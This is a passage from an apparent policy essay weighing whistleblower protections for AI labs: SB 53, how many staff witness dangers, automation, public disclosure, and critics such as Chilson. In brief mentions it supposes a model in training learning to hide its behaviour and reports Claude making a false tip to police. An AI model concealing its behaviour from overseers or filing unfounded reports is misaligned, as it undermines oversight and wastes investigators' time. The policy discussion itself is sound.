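The number of people who know about a danger may also be small. Baker and colleagues counted the contributors companies listed for several models and found 287 for OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini. Far fewer would know about any particular alarming result. Limiting access to sensitive work helps companies protect their models from spies and thieves, but it can also leave fewer people able to report a danger.

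A protection law could lead companies to tell fewer people about dangers, a worry Joshua Achiam had about public disclosure. In the example, if protection raises q, each person's chance of reporting, to 5% but the company cuts the number of people who know from twenty to five, the chance of a report is 23%, only slightly higher than the 18% without protection. To match the 64% chance with twenty people, each of the five would have to report with probability 18.5%.

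Automation may reduce the number of witnesses much further. The joint essay in Asterisk notes that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic explicitly plan to automate their own research. Baker and colleagues expect some people to remain as managers, overseers and data centre staff even if AI does all the engineering. But a data centre technician may know only that a large training run is under way, not how the model behaved in a test.

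Whistleblower protections depend on people witnessing what happens, which is a problem for those who fear concealment most. *AI 2027* expects progress to become fastest and most dangerous once AI does the research, which is also when the fewest people would be watching. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to keep many jobs controlling AI systems, so on their view there would be more witnesses.

Baker and colleagues suggest that AI systems could act as whistleblowers if companies had to train them to report violations and refuse to help with them. A company could remove this training, but the people who removed it would know about the deception and could report it. An AI system has no salary to lose, so the main problem would be reliability. Claude's false tip to the Philadelphia police shows how such a system could waste investigators' time.

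### Where the agreement ends

Public disclosure divides supporters because it raises the cost of protection. If it made the law ten times as costly, the pessimist in the example would support the law only if exposing a danger were worth at least about 44 times the original cost, which was previously the sceptic's threshold. The sceptic's threshold would rise to about 435 times the original cost, and the sceptic might well withdraw support.

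Kokotajlo signed the 2024 "right to warn" letter, which asked companies to accept public disclosure as a last resort. Yet SB 1047's protections, which he and Ball chose as their starting point, covered disclosures to officials but not to the press. Baker and colleagues also restrict their programmes to confidential reports. Kokotajlo and Ball avoided some of the dispute over public disclosure by asking companies, rather than their employees, to inform the public. A government institute could announce that a company had reached a dangerous capability without naming the company.

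The dispute over thresholds only partly divides the two camps. Someone who mainly fears human extinction has little reason to object to SB 53's requirement of more than 50 casualties, but strong reason to object if only a few employees may report. Someone who wants AI treated like other industries has more reason to object to the casualty threshold, since the federal laws for aviation and railways have none.

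Campaigners for whistleblower protection have disagreed about how many people it should cover. In the San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, Margaux Ewen of the Signals Network, which supports whistleblowers, called the narrowing of SB 53 concerning and argued for the "broadest possible scope". Sunny Gandhi of Encode defended the narrower coverage. But both groups signed the letter supporting the much broader federal bill.

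Supporters disagree most about what should happen after a report. Suppose an employee tells officials that a model in training is learning to hide its behaviour. Scher and colleagues would want the government to stop the run, because they consider a halt the only acceptable response to the risk of extinction. Carson wants binding standards and government examiners working with independent auditors. Kokotajlo and Ball's joint proposal would have companies publish the case for a model's safety but would not require a regulator's approval.

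Narayanan and Kapoor would probably want officials to investigate and learn from the evidence, but would be much warier of letting them stop the run. They doubt that anyone can judge AI risks well before a system is in use, and prefer to strengthen society's ability to withstand harm. They also oppose restricting powerful AI to a few approved companies, because one failure could then affect everyone who relied on the same model.

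Both camps would still want the official who receives a whistleblower's report to understand it. In the joint essay, they agreed that governments need more technical expertise to track AI. The *AI 2040 Transparency Plan*, part of a proposed deal between the United States and China, goes much further and considers who should have real-time access to data centres. Inspectors with that access would rely less on whistleblowers, but sceptics would have to accept a level of surveillance that few of them have endorsed.

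### The dissenters

Neil Chilson opposed SB 53 and doubted that its benefits justified its drawbacks. In *More on SB 53*, written for Out of Control while the bill was pending, he reported that some people called it the "Can't Fire AI Doomers Act". He feared that employees facing dismissal could file a weak claim, quickly get a court order and keep their jobs for months while the company appealed. The company might then pay them to settle.

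This is a real drawback, and the calculation above counts it only as part of a single figure. But an employee could not stop a dismissal merely by having once reported a danger, because a court would first need reasonable cause to believe that the company broke the law. Chilson wanted the law to require initial evidence linking the report to the dismissal. He also suggested making employees post a bond or pay the other side's costs, to discourage claims made in bad faith. A bond would deter some false claims, but also honest employees who had just lost their income.

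Chilson also objected to the rule that companies must brief their directors on internal reports every quarter. He expected that lawyers suing a company would demand records of these briefings to show that the board knew about a problem. Companies might then write cautious, empty summaries. People who fear concealment want such a record because it would show what the board knew, which is also why Chilson dislikes it. He suggested keeping the summaries out of private lawsuits while letting regulators see them, which might satisfy both sides. He still concluded that California should keep the whistleblower protections, but narrow them.

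Business groups opposing SB 53 told the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) that a special rule for one sector would set a poor precedent. A legislature could meet this objection by protecting reports of serious danger in every industry, as New York already does. That would also suit people who want AI to have ordinary oversight, though the law would be broader than the one the business groups opposed.

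Other critics think whistleblower protection is popular because it requires so little. Bullock and Arnold consider this a strength, but Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy told the San Francisco Public Press that SB 53 would be "nowhere near good enough" if California never passed another AI safety law.

The critics are right that broad support for a measure with few downsides is weak evidence of how dangerous its supporters think AI is. In the example, even someone who sees only a 5% chance of a hidden danger has good reason to support protection. But AI companies raised concerns with Wiener about SB 53's protections, so they apparently thought the protections could do some harm.

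Rosenberg's objection is strongest where officials can do little with a report, as in California when the reported danger doesn't violate any law. Giving the state power to make companies fix such dangers would burden them much more than a ban on retaliation, and many supporters of whistleblower protections would oppose it.
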